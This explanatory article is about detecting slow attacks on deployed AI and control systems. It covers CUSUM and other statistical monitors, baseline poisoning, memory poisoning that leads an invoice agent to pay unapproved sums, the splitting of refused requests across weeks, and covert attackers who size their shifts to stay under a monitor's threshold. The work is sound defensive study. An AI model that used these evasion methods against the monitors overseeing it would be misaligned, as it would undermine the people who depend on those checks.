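# Detecting slow attacks on deployed AI systems by checking their behaviour against its own history

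## Slow attacks and what it means to compare a system with its past

A slow attack on a deployed AI system is a series of small manipulations that each look like normal operation but together cause harm. A check that judges one input or action at a time will usually miss it. The standard remedy is to compare the system, its inputs or its users with their own past, add up small deviations over hours, weeks or months, and raise an alarm when the total is large enough. Security engineers have compared computer users with records of their own past activity since the 1980s. Similar methods now protect industrial plants and systems that contain learned models.

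In a maintenance system for aircraft engines, a learned model might use recent sensor data to estimate how many operating cycles an engine has left. An agent built on a large language model might then use that estimate to look up the right procedure and send out a work order. An attacker who can alter the sensor data could try to get a healthy engine taken out of service. A drop in the estimate from 120 cycles to 10 overnight would be easy to notice, so the attacker shifts the readings a little each day, keeping each new estimate close to the one before. Eventually the agent orders an urgent repair on the healthy engine, and an investigator can't point to any single reading in the log as the cause.

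*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested a version of this attack on simulated data from 100 turbofan engines. Its monitor compares each estimate with recent estimates for the same engine. The monitor raised an alarm on every engine before the first harmful order when a crude attack added one fixed distortion to the sensor data. A second test let the attacker re-plan at every step and stay within what the monitor would accept. The monitor caught none of these attacks in time, and the attacker could cause a false repair order on 64% of the sensor windows from healthy engines. That figure is an upper bound, because the simulated attacker could set the estimate to any value that a bounded distortion of the sensors could produce, and a real attacker would have less control.

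The same group's lower bound for such an attack is about 3.4 sensor windows for a fully healthy engine, so the attack might be over in a handful of readings. Corrupting a model through its training data could take months. Both are slow attacks because the definition depends on the attack's structure, in which the monitor accepts each of many steps but the steps together cause harm. Whether an attack is slow therefore depends on the check used. A drift that no test of single readings can find may be obvious in a plot of a month's readings.

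An attack can also be small without being slow. Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, altered the readings of 3 of an engine's 21 sensors by a few hundredths of a percent, well inside the limits on the sensors' data sheets, so every reading passed its range check. For one engine, the estimate of remaining life jumped to around 200 cycles while the true figure was falling below 100. The shift in the readings was constant or random from the start and never grew, and the estimate jumped when the shift began, so a monitor that kept the engine's own history would have had a sudden change to detect.

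### Four things an attacker can move slowly

The attack in the engine case targets sensor inputs, and a similar attack on a water plant is simpler. The attacker reports a tank level that rises slightly more slowly than the real level, so the controller leaves the inlet open and the tank overflows while the display still shows room.

Retraining data are a second target. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model every month on payments that nobody disputed. An attacker who makes a few slightly odd payments each month and disputes none of them teaches the model to accept odd payments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of US government advice, lists statistical bias and manipulated metadata among the subtler forms of poisoned training data.

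An attacker can also spread requests over a user's history. A chat assistant might refuse to explain a dangerous procedure from start to finish, yet answer a question about one harmless-looking part of it each week. To combine these requests into one history, the defender needs linkage, the ability to tell that several requests or accounts belong to one actor.

Finally, a slow attack can work through an agent's stored memory. An agent that pays invoices might keep notes between sessions. An email mentions that one supplier's bills under $200 need no second approval, and the agent writes this down. A later email puts the limit at $400. Six months later, the agent pays $5,000 without asking anyone, although no note differed much from the previous one. The agent's history is an unreliable baseline because its notes already contain the earlier steps of the attack.

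### Baselines, residuals and alarms

A monitor's baseline is the record or model of normal behaviour with which it compares new behaviour. A fixed baseline is set before deployment, and live data never change it. A monitor with an updating baseline re-estimates normal behaviour from recent live data. Updating lets the baseline adjust to seasons, wear and new users, but it also lets an attacker shift the baseline by feeding the monitor data that it accepts, which is called baseline poisoning. The engine attack worked this way, because the monitor added every estimate it accepted to the history against which it judged the next one.

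Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, split the comparison into two steps. A model predicts the next observation, and the difference between what it predicts and what the sensors report is the residual. In symbols, with *y* for the observation, *ŷ* for the prediction and *k* for the time step:

*r*ₖ = *y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ

A test on the residual then determines whether to raise an alarm. A stateless test uses each observation alone and raises an alarm whenever the size of *r*ₖ reaches a threshold. A stateful test also uses earlier observations, for instance through a moving average or a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up residuals above an allowance.

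The same group compared stateless and stateful tests on a room-sized water-treatment plant, where a pump adds acid to hold the water's pH near 7. Water below pH 5 damages the filter membranes and pipes. The group predicted the pH from the pump commands and set both tests to a false-alarm probability of 0.01. When they faked the pH sensor's readings, both tests raised an alarm. When they tampered with the pump so that it kept running while reporting that it was off, only the stateful test raised an alarm. Presumably the prediction error at each step was too small to cross the stateless test's threshold, but it persisted for longer than noise would.

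A false alarm is one raised when no attack is under way. The time between false alarms, written γ, is the average number of checks a monitor makes before it raises one. Detection delay is the average time from the start of an attack to the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both, and most of the design work on such monitors goes into balancing fewer false alarms against faster detection.

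### The system's own past, a law, and the behaviour of peers

A monitor can check a system's behaviour against that system's own past or against a fixed range for the whole class of machine. Arunkumar and colleagues compared the two methods on engines whose estimates of remaining life run from 0 to 125 cycles. An attacker who wants to hide a failing engine might raise its estimate from 10 to 70, which is normal for an engine of that type but implausible for one that was just at 10. With the fixed range, a single undetected step could change the decision to "no action" on 15% of the sensor windows from nearly worn-out engines. Comparison with each engine's own recent estimates reduced that to zero. For healthy engines that an attacker wanted to make look worn out, the corresponding figure fell from 53% to under 5%.

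Part of that gain comes from using rules that always hold. A worn machine does not repair itself, so between repairs its remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. Similarly, the change in a water tank's volume must equal what flowed in minus what flowed out. An attacker who manipulates the data a model learns from cannot change these rules. *BALLAST* (2026), a defence for industrial control networks, uses this to check its digital twin, a learned model that runs alongside the plant and predicts its state. If the twin closely matches the sensors but the readings violate the water balance, someone has manipulated the sensor data and the twin has learned the manipulation, which a comparison with the past alone would have missed.

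Checks based on physical laws can also be evaded. An attacker who alters the sensor readings and the command logs together can make the water add up, and *BALLAST* leaves that attacker out of scope. The engine rule has a subtler weakness. Estimates of remaining life are noisy, so the monitor has to allow a margin at each step, and it measures each step from a figure in the accepted history. A patient attacker can use that margin repeatedly, moving the estimate a little further each time. The law still holds for the engine throughout, but the monitor can check only the estimates.

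The remaining option is to compare a system with its peers, such as other engines in the fleet or other customers with similar accounts. Peers help most when a system has little history of its own. Arunkumar and colleagues used other engines to learn how much a healthy engine's estimates normally vary, and their guarantee on false alarms at a 5% target needs at least 19 complete histories. They had two for a metro train's air compressor, so the guarantee did not apply, and the monitor escalated 7.5% of normal windows to a human. Peers are also less useful when one attack shifts the whole fleet together, because its members still resemble each other.

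### Why unusual and hostile are different properties

*BALLAST* has a rule for cases where the twin's predictions and the sensor readings drift apart by more than 5% of the normal operating range but the water balance still holds. The twin is then wrong, either because an attacker has corrupted it or because the plant has changed since the twin was trained. The rule uses speed to distinguish the two, treating a gap that opens within an hour as an attack and sending one that opens over weeks to maintenance as wear.

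That rule can flag an unusual but harmless change as an attack and treat a real attack as routine. If a technician replaces a worn pump with a stronger one, the gap may well open within the hour, and the monitor reports an attack. If an attacker corrupts the twin a little each day for six weeks, the same gap opens gradually, and the monitor issues a maintenance ticket.

The rule is sensible for sorting daily events, because most slow gaps probably are wear. Government advice contains the same rule. Guidance on protecting AI data, issued in May 2025 by the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency), the FBI and other agencies, treats maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. According to CPO Magazine, the agencies advise readers to recognise drift by a gradual loss of accuracy and poisoning by sharp spikes. A slow attacker needs the defender to believe this, so it is safer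 to use "drift" for any gradual change in data or behaviour, innocent or not, and to leave the cause open until someone has looked.

An attacker can go further and imitate the monitor's usual pattern of false alarms. Noise makes any working monitor raise an occasional false alarm, and operators might grow suspicious if these stopped. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) therefore models an attacker who, from the first step, pushes a system slowly towards an unsafe state while deliberately triggering alarms at the usual rate. If 2% of checks normally end in an alarm, 2% still do during the attack, so the number of alarms does not reveal it.

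Some designers accept that their monitor cannot tell whether an attack caused a change. *Digital Twin Degradation* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) describes a detector that accumulates disagreement between a digital twin and its plant but does not try to classify the cause as lost data, delayed data or an attack. It relies on persistence to filter out brief, innocent disturbances. Long-lasting innocent disturbances will still get through, and a person has to tell them from attacks.

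Denning (1987) proposed a general model of intrusion detection that uses a computer's audit records to build statistical profiles of how each user behaves towards files, programs and other objects, and flags departures from them. This approach, called anomaly detection, requires no knowledge of the particular system, its weak points or the type of intrusion. The alternative, signature detection, searches for the known patterns of past attacks and treats everything else as normal. It does little against a slow attack, because no single step matches a known pattern. Developers of anomaly detection soon noticed that profiles can miss slow attacks too. Lecture slides from SRI, a research institute in California, describe a later system, NIDES, which updated its profiles daily and gave old data less and less weight. The slides note that an intruder could defeat it by "slowly moving to a new norm",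 and that for an insider who has always abused his access, abuse is the norm. The suggested remedies include profiles of whole groups, tests for trends, and outright prohibitions, which do not adapt to past behaviour.

### What counts as success

The share of attacks caught, the natural score for a monitor, stops being useful against a serious attacker. Urbina and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker, who knows the model, the test and the threshold and adjusts to all of them. If such an attacker also keeps every step within what the monitor accepts (a covert attacker), the share caught is zero by definition for every monitor. Monitors still differ in how much damage they allow, because a tighter monitor forces the attacker to take smaller steps, which do less harm per hour. Urbina and colleagues therefore plot the furthest an undetected attacker can push the plant per unit of time against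 the average time between false alarms. One monitor is better than another if it lets the attacker do less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

They prefer time between false alarms to a percentage because how often a given percentage interrupts operators depends on how often the monitor checks. Kampourakis and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 2%. If 2% of checks end in a false alarm, a monitor that checks once an hour raises one about every two days, and a monitor that checks every second raises more than one a minute. Precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be real attacks, also depends on how rare attacks are, so it can be very low even when the false-alarm rate is low.

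At the water plant, Urbina and colleagues had covert attackers lower the pH while a stateful test was running, and varied only the model that made the predictions. The water fell below pH 5 in under three minutes with a simple linear model and in more than five with their most detailed one. An attacker with enough time could succeed against either model, but the detailed one gave operators at least two more minutes to notice the attack by some other means.

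## How a monitor adds up small deviations

The more detailed model at the water plant improved only the prediction, which is one step in a sequence that nearly all such monitors share. An engineer chooses a signal to watch, and a model predicts its next value. A test adds up the residuals, which are the differences between the observed and predicted values, and compares the total with a threshold. Someone has to respond when the total crosses the threshold.

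### Choosing a signal and predicting it

The signal has to change when the attack does harm, and it is easy to pick one that doesn't. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn conversations in which language models kept track of things like a budget or a warehouse's stock. Even with no attacker, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Şenol also tested signals that an operator could compute without knowing the correct answers, such as the similarity between several replies to the same question. For GPT-4o-mini, this similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, because a model that starts from a wrong figure can repeat the same mistake consistently. A test that adds up drops in similarity would not have raised an alarm. The models were small and are now old, so the loss of accuracy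 may not carry over to current ones, but the problem with this signal probably does.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends watching an agent's actions, such as its tool use, because they show a change in behaviour more directly than the input data do.

The prediction can be as simple as a weighted sum of the last few readings, a common type of model that Urbina and colleagues describe alongside another that also uses the commands sent to the machine. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate of the plant's state after every reading by a set fraction of the error. Because all of these models take recent readings as inputs, an attacker who alters the readings also alters the next prediction, and the residual comes out smaller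 than the real deviation.

With several sensors, Murguia and Ruths combine the residuals into one number by squaring them and scaling them by their normal spread. For *m* sensors, this number averages *m* when nothing is wrong. Squaring helps when the defender does not know which way an attacker will push, but it makes small shifts harder to find. If one sensor's residual shifts by half a standard deviation, the scaled square rises on average from 1 to 1.25. The standard deviation of that square is about 1.4, so the shift is now less than a fifth of a standard deviation. A defender who knows which direction is dangerous is therefore better off keeping the residual's sign.

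### Windows, weighted averages and CUSUM

Let *x*(*t*) be the residual at check *t*, divided by its normal standard deviation. The moving window averages the last *W* residuals:

*M*(*t*) = [*x*(*t*) + *x*(*t*−1) + … + *x*(*t*−*W*+1)] / *W*

Averaging the last *W* checks shrinks independent noise by a factor of √*W*. With *W* = 25, noise of 1 falls to 0.2, so a lasting shift of 0.5 is 2.5 times the noise. Checks older than that drop out of the average, so short bursts of attack more than *W* checks apart never fall in the same window. The threshold is also awkward to calculate, because neighbouring windows share most of their readings. *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables* (2019) found that a standard approximation for the time between false alarms is inaccurate for short windows unless corrected.

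The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) drops old readings gradually:

*E*(*t*) = *λx*(*t*) + (1−*λ*)*E*(*t*−1)

A reading loses half its weight about every seven checks with *λ* = 0.1, and about every 69 checks with *λ* = 0.01. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), which compares such tests for medical AI, rates the EWMA as more convenient than CUSUM and no worse in performance.

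CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control, keeps a running total:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *k* is the allowance. In normal operation the residuals average zero, so subtracting *k* at each check pulls the total back towards zero. Once the total reaches zero, earlier residuals no longer affect it. During a shift larger than *k*, the total tends to grow for as long as the shift lasts, whereas a windowed average or an EWMA levels off at the size of the shift. CUSUM tends to miss shifts smaller than *k*, which the allowance cancels on average, and bursts separated by long pauses. With *k* = 0.25, 12 quiet checks are typically enough to remove the effect of a burst that added 3 to the total.

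The allowance is necessary. Murguia and Ruths point out that if the inputs are never negative, as with squared residuals, too small an allowance lets the total grow past any threshold.

Machine-learning papers often call this test the Page-Hinkley test. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that the two are mathematically equivalent, and that machine-learning papers on drift include little or no discussion of how much the monitored process normally varies. This is a serious omission because an allowance of 0.25 can't be interpreted without a measurement of that variation.

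A slow attack leaves traces in old data, but it usually starts after a long normal period. A test that gives old data more weight than new would therefore give most weight to readings from before the attack. Several published methods favour old data in this way. Knoth, Woodall and Saleh (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, reject the evidence for these methods because the comparisons either used a weak competing method or tested only changes present from the first check.

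### 208 checks against 31

Suppose the residuals are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and the defender worries only about upward shifts. Normal noise exceeds 3.09 with probability 0.001, so a monitor that compares each residual separately with that threshold raises a false alarm about once in 1,000 checks. If an attack shifts every residual up by 0.5, the noise only has to exceed 2.59 to trigger the alarm. This happens with probability 0.0048 on each check, so the monitor takes an average of 1/0.0048, or about 208, checks to raise an alarm.

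For CUSUM, Conover, Tercero-Gómez and Cordero-Franco (2019), in *An Approach to Statistical Process Control that is New, Nonparametric, Simple*, reproduce a standard table of thresholds. With *k* = 0.25 and 1,000 checks between false alarms, it gives 8.585. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use, allows anyone to check this:

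average number of checks to an alarm = (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

Δ is the shift minus the allowance, and *b* is the threshold plus 1.166, here 9.751. With no shift, Δ is −0.25 and the formula gives (131.0 − 4.9 − 1)/0.125, or about 1,001 checks. With a shift of 0.5, Δ is +0.25 and the formula gives (0.008 + 4.876 − 1)/0.125, or about 31 checks. CUSUM detects the same shift almost seven times faster at the same rate of false alarms.

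The same arithmetic for other shifts:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single-check test: average checks to alarm | CUSUM: average checks to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 717 | 327 |
| 0.25 | 443 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 208 | 31 |
| 1 | 55 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

The single-check test wins only on large jumps, so it makes sense to run one next to CUSUM.

The twelve residuals below illustrate what CUSUM detects. The largest is 1.5, which noise alone exceeds about once in 15 checks.

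| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| CUSUM total | 0.65 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 2.50 | 3.35 | 3.60 | 4.75 | 5.40 | 6.35 | 6.90 | 8.15 | 9.00 |

The total passes 8.585 at the twelfth check. Every residual is well below 3.09, but twelve positive residuals in a row would happen by chance only once in 4,096 runs of twelve checks.

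CUSUM's advantage grows when false alarms must be rarer. If operators can tolerate only one false alarm in 10,000 checks, the single-check threshold rises to 3.72 and its average delay for a shift of 0.5 rises from 208 checks to about 1,550, while CUSUM's rises from 31 to 49. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) restates the classical result that, for a fixed shift, CUSUM's delay grows with the logarithm of γ, the time between false alarms. In the example above, each doubling of γ adds five or six checks. No other test with the same γ has a shorter worst-case delay, provided that the observations are independent and the defender knows their distribution before and after the change. A covert attacker can make the delay grow faster than logarithmically by choosing the size of the shift based on γ.

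A defender who knows the distribution after the change knows the size of the shift, and the best allowance *k* is half that size. A wrong guess about the shift slows detection somewhat. A defender who expects a shift of 1 would set *k* = 0.5, with a threshold of 5.071 for the same γ. Detecting a shift of 0.5 then takes about 39 checks instead of 31, and detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 440 instead of 327.

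If the attacker could push in either direction, the defender needs a second CUSUM to detect downward shifts. Two tests that each raise one false alarm every 1,000 checks will together raise one every 500, according to Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay's rule for combining them. Raising both thresholds to restore the combined rate to one every 1,000 increases the delay in detecting a shift of 0.5 to about 36 checks, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

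### What happens when the assumptions fail

Real systems rarely produce independent residuals with stable noise. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists what changes in a language model deployment even without an attack, including the prompts, the users, the retrieved documents and the model itself. Each observation in a conversation also depends on earlier ones. The paper suggests testing for a change in how each observation depends on the past, which is sensible but requires a model of that dependence.

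Dependence between residuals makes false alarms more frequent because CUSUM counts a lingering deviation again at every check. If each residual carries over 0.3 of the one before, long sums vary about a third more than they would with independent noise. False alarms also become more frequent when the noise increases. If its standard deviation grows by a fifth and nobody adjusts the test, the CUSUM in the example raises a false alarm about every 320 checks instead of every 1,000, and the single-check test raises one about every 200.

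Seasonality causes more regular false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a customer-service chatbot every ten minutes, and its residuals run half a standard deviation high on Mondays because more people complain then. The shift lasts all day, so CUSUM will typically raise an alarm about five hours into every Monday. Predicting Mondays separately would solve this, but a year of records contains only 52 Mondays to learn from. Operators may prefer to raise the threshold, but a real attack could then deviate further on other days without being detected.

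A software release causes a sudden, lasting shift in behaviour, which the monitor correctly detects. The usual response is to re-estimate the baseline on the new version, but if an attack starts in the same week, the new baseline will include the shift it causes. Gradual changes in who uses the system are even harder to handle. If a company slowly gains customers in another country, its residuals may rise for months, much as they would in a slow attack.

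### Setting the threshold from past data

The example assumed the defender knew the normal mean exactly. With 50 past observations, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.14 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that much, normal residuals come out slightly too high, and the CUSUM in the example raises a false alarm about every 220 checks. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, false alarms come about every 6,600 checks, but a shift of 0.5 takes 52 checks to find instead of 31.

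*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) measured how often CUSUM tests with thresholds based on past data reached a target of 100 checks between false alarms. Only about half did. When the threshold was based on 50 past observations, more than one test in five reached less than half the target. The paper's remedy is to resample the past data many times, see how far the estimates vary, and raise the threshold until 90% of tests would meet the target. This delayed detection only slightly, so there is little reason not to do it.

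Noise may also not follow a normal distribution. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) sets CUSUM limits by resampling past data, without assuming any particular shape for the noise, because a wrong assumption can cause many false alarms. Conover and colleagues instead rank each new reading among all earlier ones and convert the rank to a normal score. A single reading then needs at least 370 predecessors before it can cross a limit of three standard deviations, but a CUSUM of the scores can raise an alarm after seven. This makes the CUSUM suitable for a system with a short history. However, the baseline used for ranking updates with each new reading, so an attacker can poison it.

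A conversation or a user may have so little history that no threshold works well. Şenol derived the smallest fall in accuracy that a window of *W* answers can reveal when *m* conversations are pooled:

*δ* ≥ (*z*₁₋α *σ*₀ + *z*_β *σ*₁) / √(*mW*)

The two *z* terms are standard normal values for the chosen false-alarm probability α and detection probability β, and *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are the spread of single answers before and after the fall in accuracy. With a starting accuracy of 80%, 20 answers per window, a 5% false-alarm probability and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest fall a monitor can detect is 24 percentage points from one conversation and 5 points from 18 pooled conversations. These figures assume a single test, and correcting for 67 successive tests raises them to 38 and 9 points. Pooling helps detect an attack that shifts the model for everyone, such as poisoned retraining data,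 but it makes an attack on one user harder to detect because the other conversations dilute the effect.

Şenol's results also show that alarm thresholds set on one model can work poorly on another. A CUSUM on accuracy with thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini raised no alarms in that model's 12 steady conversations, but the same thresholds raised alarms in 3 of 12 with Llama-3 70B. Even after 12 steady conversations without an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 such conversations.

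A threshold set from past data can catch an attack on sensors or retraining data that starts after the record ends and produces a large enough shift, but not one that was already under way. Şenol encountered a similar problem without an attack. The models' accuracy began falling at turn 1, so the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour were collapsing, and in most configurations no accuracy threshold could meet the 5% false-alarm target.

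### Running a fast and a slow baseline

A fast baseline compares current behaviour with the last hours or days, and a slow one compares it with a record from months ago or with a fixed reference. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used a fast baseline to monitor 189 commercial language-model services for over four months. They sent each service the same one-letter prompt every hour and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words or word fragments. Their test compares the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them, roughly one day's data with the previous day's. It reports a change only when the difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. The test flagged 37 suspected changes. None of the providers the group contacted about earlier suspected changes would confirm details,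 so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown.

That rule suits sudden replacements of a model, but a patient attacker could pass it indefinitely. Suppose the monitored value rises by 0.005 standard deviations an hour. However long this continues, the drift raises each day's average by only 0.12 over the previous day's, while noise alone makes two daily averages differ by about 0.29. With a fixed reference and the settings from the example, a CUSUM would cross its threshold after about 109 hours from the drift alone. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as a possible alternative, and it would help here as long as the reference stayed fixed.

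A fixed reference has the opposite weakness. Harmless changes keep adding up from the day it is set, until people stop taking the alarms seriously. Running both baselines makes the alarms easier to interpret, because a sudden change in sensors or in a model's outputs should trigger both, while a gradual one should trigger only the slow baseline. The two will miss an attack that moves too fast for the slow baseline to add up but stays within the noise of the fast one, especially if it needs only a few steps, like the attack on the engine monitor.

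Neither baseline works until it has enough data. Şenol's original monitor needed 20 answers to fill its window and then skipped the next 20 window values, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. On simulated data with a 30-point shift at turn 31, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30 raised an alarm by turn 33 in 45% of runs, while the original monitor did so in none.

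### Sending the same test inputs again

Much of the drift in a deployed language model comes from its users. A defender can remove that source by sending the model a fixed set of test inputs at intervals and comparing the answers with earlier ones. *You've Changed* (2025) found that even crude features of the answers, such as word counts and the share of long words, can show whether two batches came from the same model if the batches are large enough.

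The one-letter prompt is a much cheaper version. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, so even an unrelated prompt gives slightly different probabilities afterwards. In laboratory tests on small open models, Chauvin and colleagues could often detect a single step of fine-tuning this way. But only 23% of the services they could reach on one large gateway returned the probabilities.

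Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes using prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. To find them, they send many short random prompts three times each, with sampling randomness set to its minimum, and keep those that produce more than one answer. A tiny change in the model is enough to break such a tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time. The group recorded 50 answers per prompt from each of 53 services as a fixed reference, then sampled each prompt three times a day for 23 days. They found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

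Such checks might have shortened some real failures. The same paper describes infrastructure bugs that degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. Those bugs were accidental, but xAI blamed rogue employees for two of three incidents that year in which altered instructions reached users of its chatbot Grok. Repeated test inputs can reveal such changes to a model's standing instructions.

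Among slow attacks, repeating the same inputs is best suited to detecting gradual corruption of the model itself, provided that the reference stays fixed. Chauvin and colleagues found that every method struggled to detect LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, because one LoRA step moved a model thousands of times less than an ordinary step. Such small steps may add up to a detectable difference from a fixed reference, but comparing today's answers with yesterday's measures little more than one step at a time. Planned retraining also breaks the method. A bank that retrains its fraud model every month expects different answers every month, and if it takes a new reference each time, the effects of any poisoned data from that month become part of the reference.

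Repeating the same inputs cannot reveal an attack that leaves the model unchanged. A fixed prompt doesn't include false sensor readings or a harmful request that someone has spread over several weeks. To detect such a request, a monitor has to read the user's text history. An agent's stored notes are a special case because a test can include them. The military testing paper proposes running an agent many times on the same task, with the model version, tools and starting memory all fixed, to measure how much its behaviour normally varies. This gives a sound basis for deciding how much variation to allow in the agent's whole sequence of actions. But resetting the memory before each run also removes any notes that an attacker has planted, so the defender would need to repeat the test with a copy of the agent's live memory and compare the two sets of runs.

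## Mathematical results on attackers who stay close to normal

If a monitor adds up deviations, an attacker can make each deviation smaller. The attack then does less harm per hour but lasts longer before the alarm. Whether this raises or lowers the total harm depends on the monitor, what the attacker knows, and how harm grows with the size of the deviation.

### Lorden's problem

Most of the mathematics starts from a quality-control problem that Lorden (1971) set in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. Observations follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards. The defender wants the alarm rule with the shortest average detection delay in the worst case, among all rules whose average time between false alarms is at least γ. The worst case is taken over every possible start time and everything the monitor could have observed beforehand.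 For CUSUM, the worst case is an attack that starts when the running total is at zero, because the total then has the furthest to rise before the alarm.

Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM solves this problem exactly if it adds up log-likelihood ratios. A log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how many times more probable an observation is under attack than in normal operation. If the residuals are normally distributed and the shift is known, this version is the same as the previous section's CUSUM with an allowance of half the shift.

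For large γ, Lorden's classical result gives the delay of the best rule:

delay ≈ log γ / *D*

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation made during the attack. It measures how much evidence each check contributes, and it is zero only if the attacked data have the same distribution as normal data. If an attack shifts residuals with a standard deviation of 1 by a constant μ, then *D* = μ²/2.

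The detection delay grows with the logarithm of γ because the threshold does. Chance produces misleading evidence of strength e^*h* about once in e^*h* checks, up to a constant factor, so a threshold of roughly log γ keeps false alarms rare enough. An attack raises the log of the evidence by *D* per check on average, so it reaches the threshold after about log γ / *D* checks.

Because *D* depends on the square of the shift, an attacker who halves the shift makes the attack last four times as long, which doubles the total harm if harm per hour is proportional to the shift. The formula puts no limit on this growth, so it must be wrong for very small shifts. If a monitor checks once an hour and raises one false alarm a year, γ = 8,760. For a shift of 0.0107 standard deviations, the formula then predicts a delay of 18 years, although the monitor would raise an alarm within about a year even without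 an attack. The formula fails here because it holds the shift fixed while γ grows, as if the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

### What an attacker gains by knowing γ

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, let the attacker choose the shift after learning γ. They model the running sum of residuals as Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and call μ the drift because it makes this sum drift upwards. In this model, two exact formulas describe CUSUM with threshold *h*:

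γ = (2/μ²)(e^*h* − *h* − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1)

Given γ and μ, the first formula determines *h*, and the second then gives the delay. The outcome depends on μ√γ. Over γ checks, the attack adds μγ to the sum of residuals, while noise typically moves the sum by √γ, so μ√γ is the ratio of the attack to the noise over the time between two false alarms. As γ grows, three things can happen:

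- If μ√γ grows without limit, the delay is about (2/μ²) log(γμ²). The attack still stands out from the noise, and the monitor usually detects it long before a false alarm is due.
- If μ√γ settles at a positive constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ. For μ = 1/√γ, the fraction is 56%.
- If μ√γ shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ itself. The monitor raises alarms at the same rate as with no attack, so the alarm that ends the attack is in effect a false alarm.

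Ramtin, Nain and Towsley call an attacker covert if the delay grows in proportion to γ. This requires μ√γ to stay bounded.

Damage here means the shift, μ, multiplied by the detection delay. While the attack stands out from the noise, damage is about 2 log(γμ²)/μ, so a smaller shift does more damage. Once the noise hides the attack, the delay can't grow much beyond γ, and damage is about μγ, so a smaller shift does less. The most damaging shift therefore lies between these two cases and is proportional to 1/√γ. Maximising the damage in the exact formulas gives a worst shift of about 3.3/√γ, for which the attack lasts 23% of γ on average and does about 0.77√γ of damage.

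### A worked example with one false alarm a year

Suppose an AI agent approves refunds for a large shop, and a monitor compares each hour's total with a forecast. The total normally varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of $100, and the operators accept one false alarm a year. An attacker gets the agent to approve the same amount in fraudulent refunds every hour. The harm is proportional to the shift in the hourly total, because each extra dollar approved is a dollar lost.

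If the attacker takes $100 an hour, a shift of one standard deviation, the first formula gives *h* = 8.39 and the second gives a delay of about 15 hours, so the shop loses about $1,500. If the attacker takes $1.07 an hour, which is 1/√γ standard deviations, the attack lasts about 206 days and costs the shop $5,300. The most damaging rate is about $3.50 an hour, or 0.035 standard deviations, which lasts about 86 days and costs $7,200. In the theorem's units, these losses are 15, 53 and 72.

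An attacker who takes 10 cents an hour goes undetected for 343 days on average but gets only about $800, so taking as little as possible is a poor strategy. In Ramtin and his colleagues' model, the attacker has to know γ at least roughly to pick a good amount.

Tolerating more false alarms helps much more against a patient attacker than against a careless one. Because of the square root, accepting four false alarms a year instead of one halves the largest expected loss, to $3,600. The same change shortens the delay in detecting the $100 thief only from 15 hours to 12.

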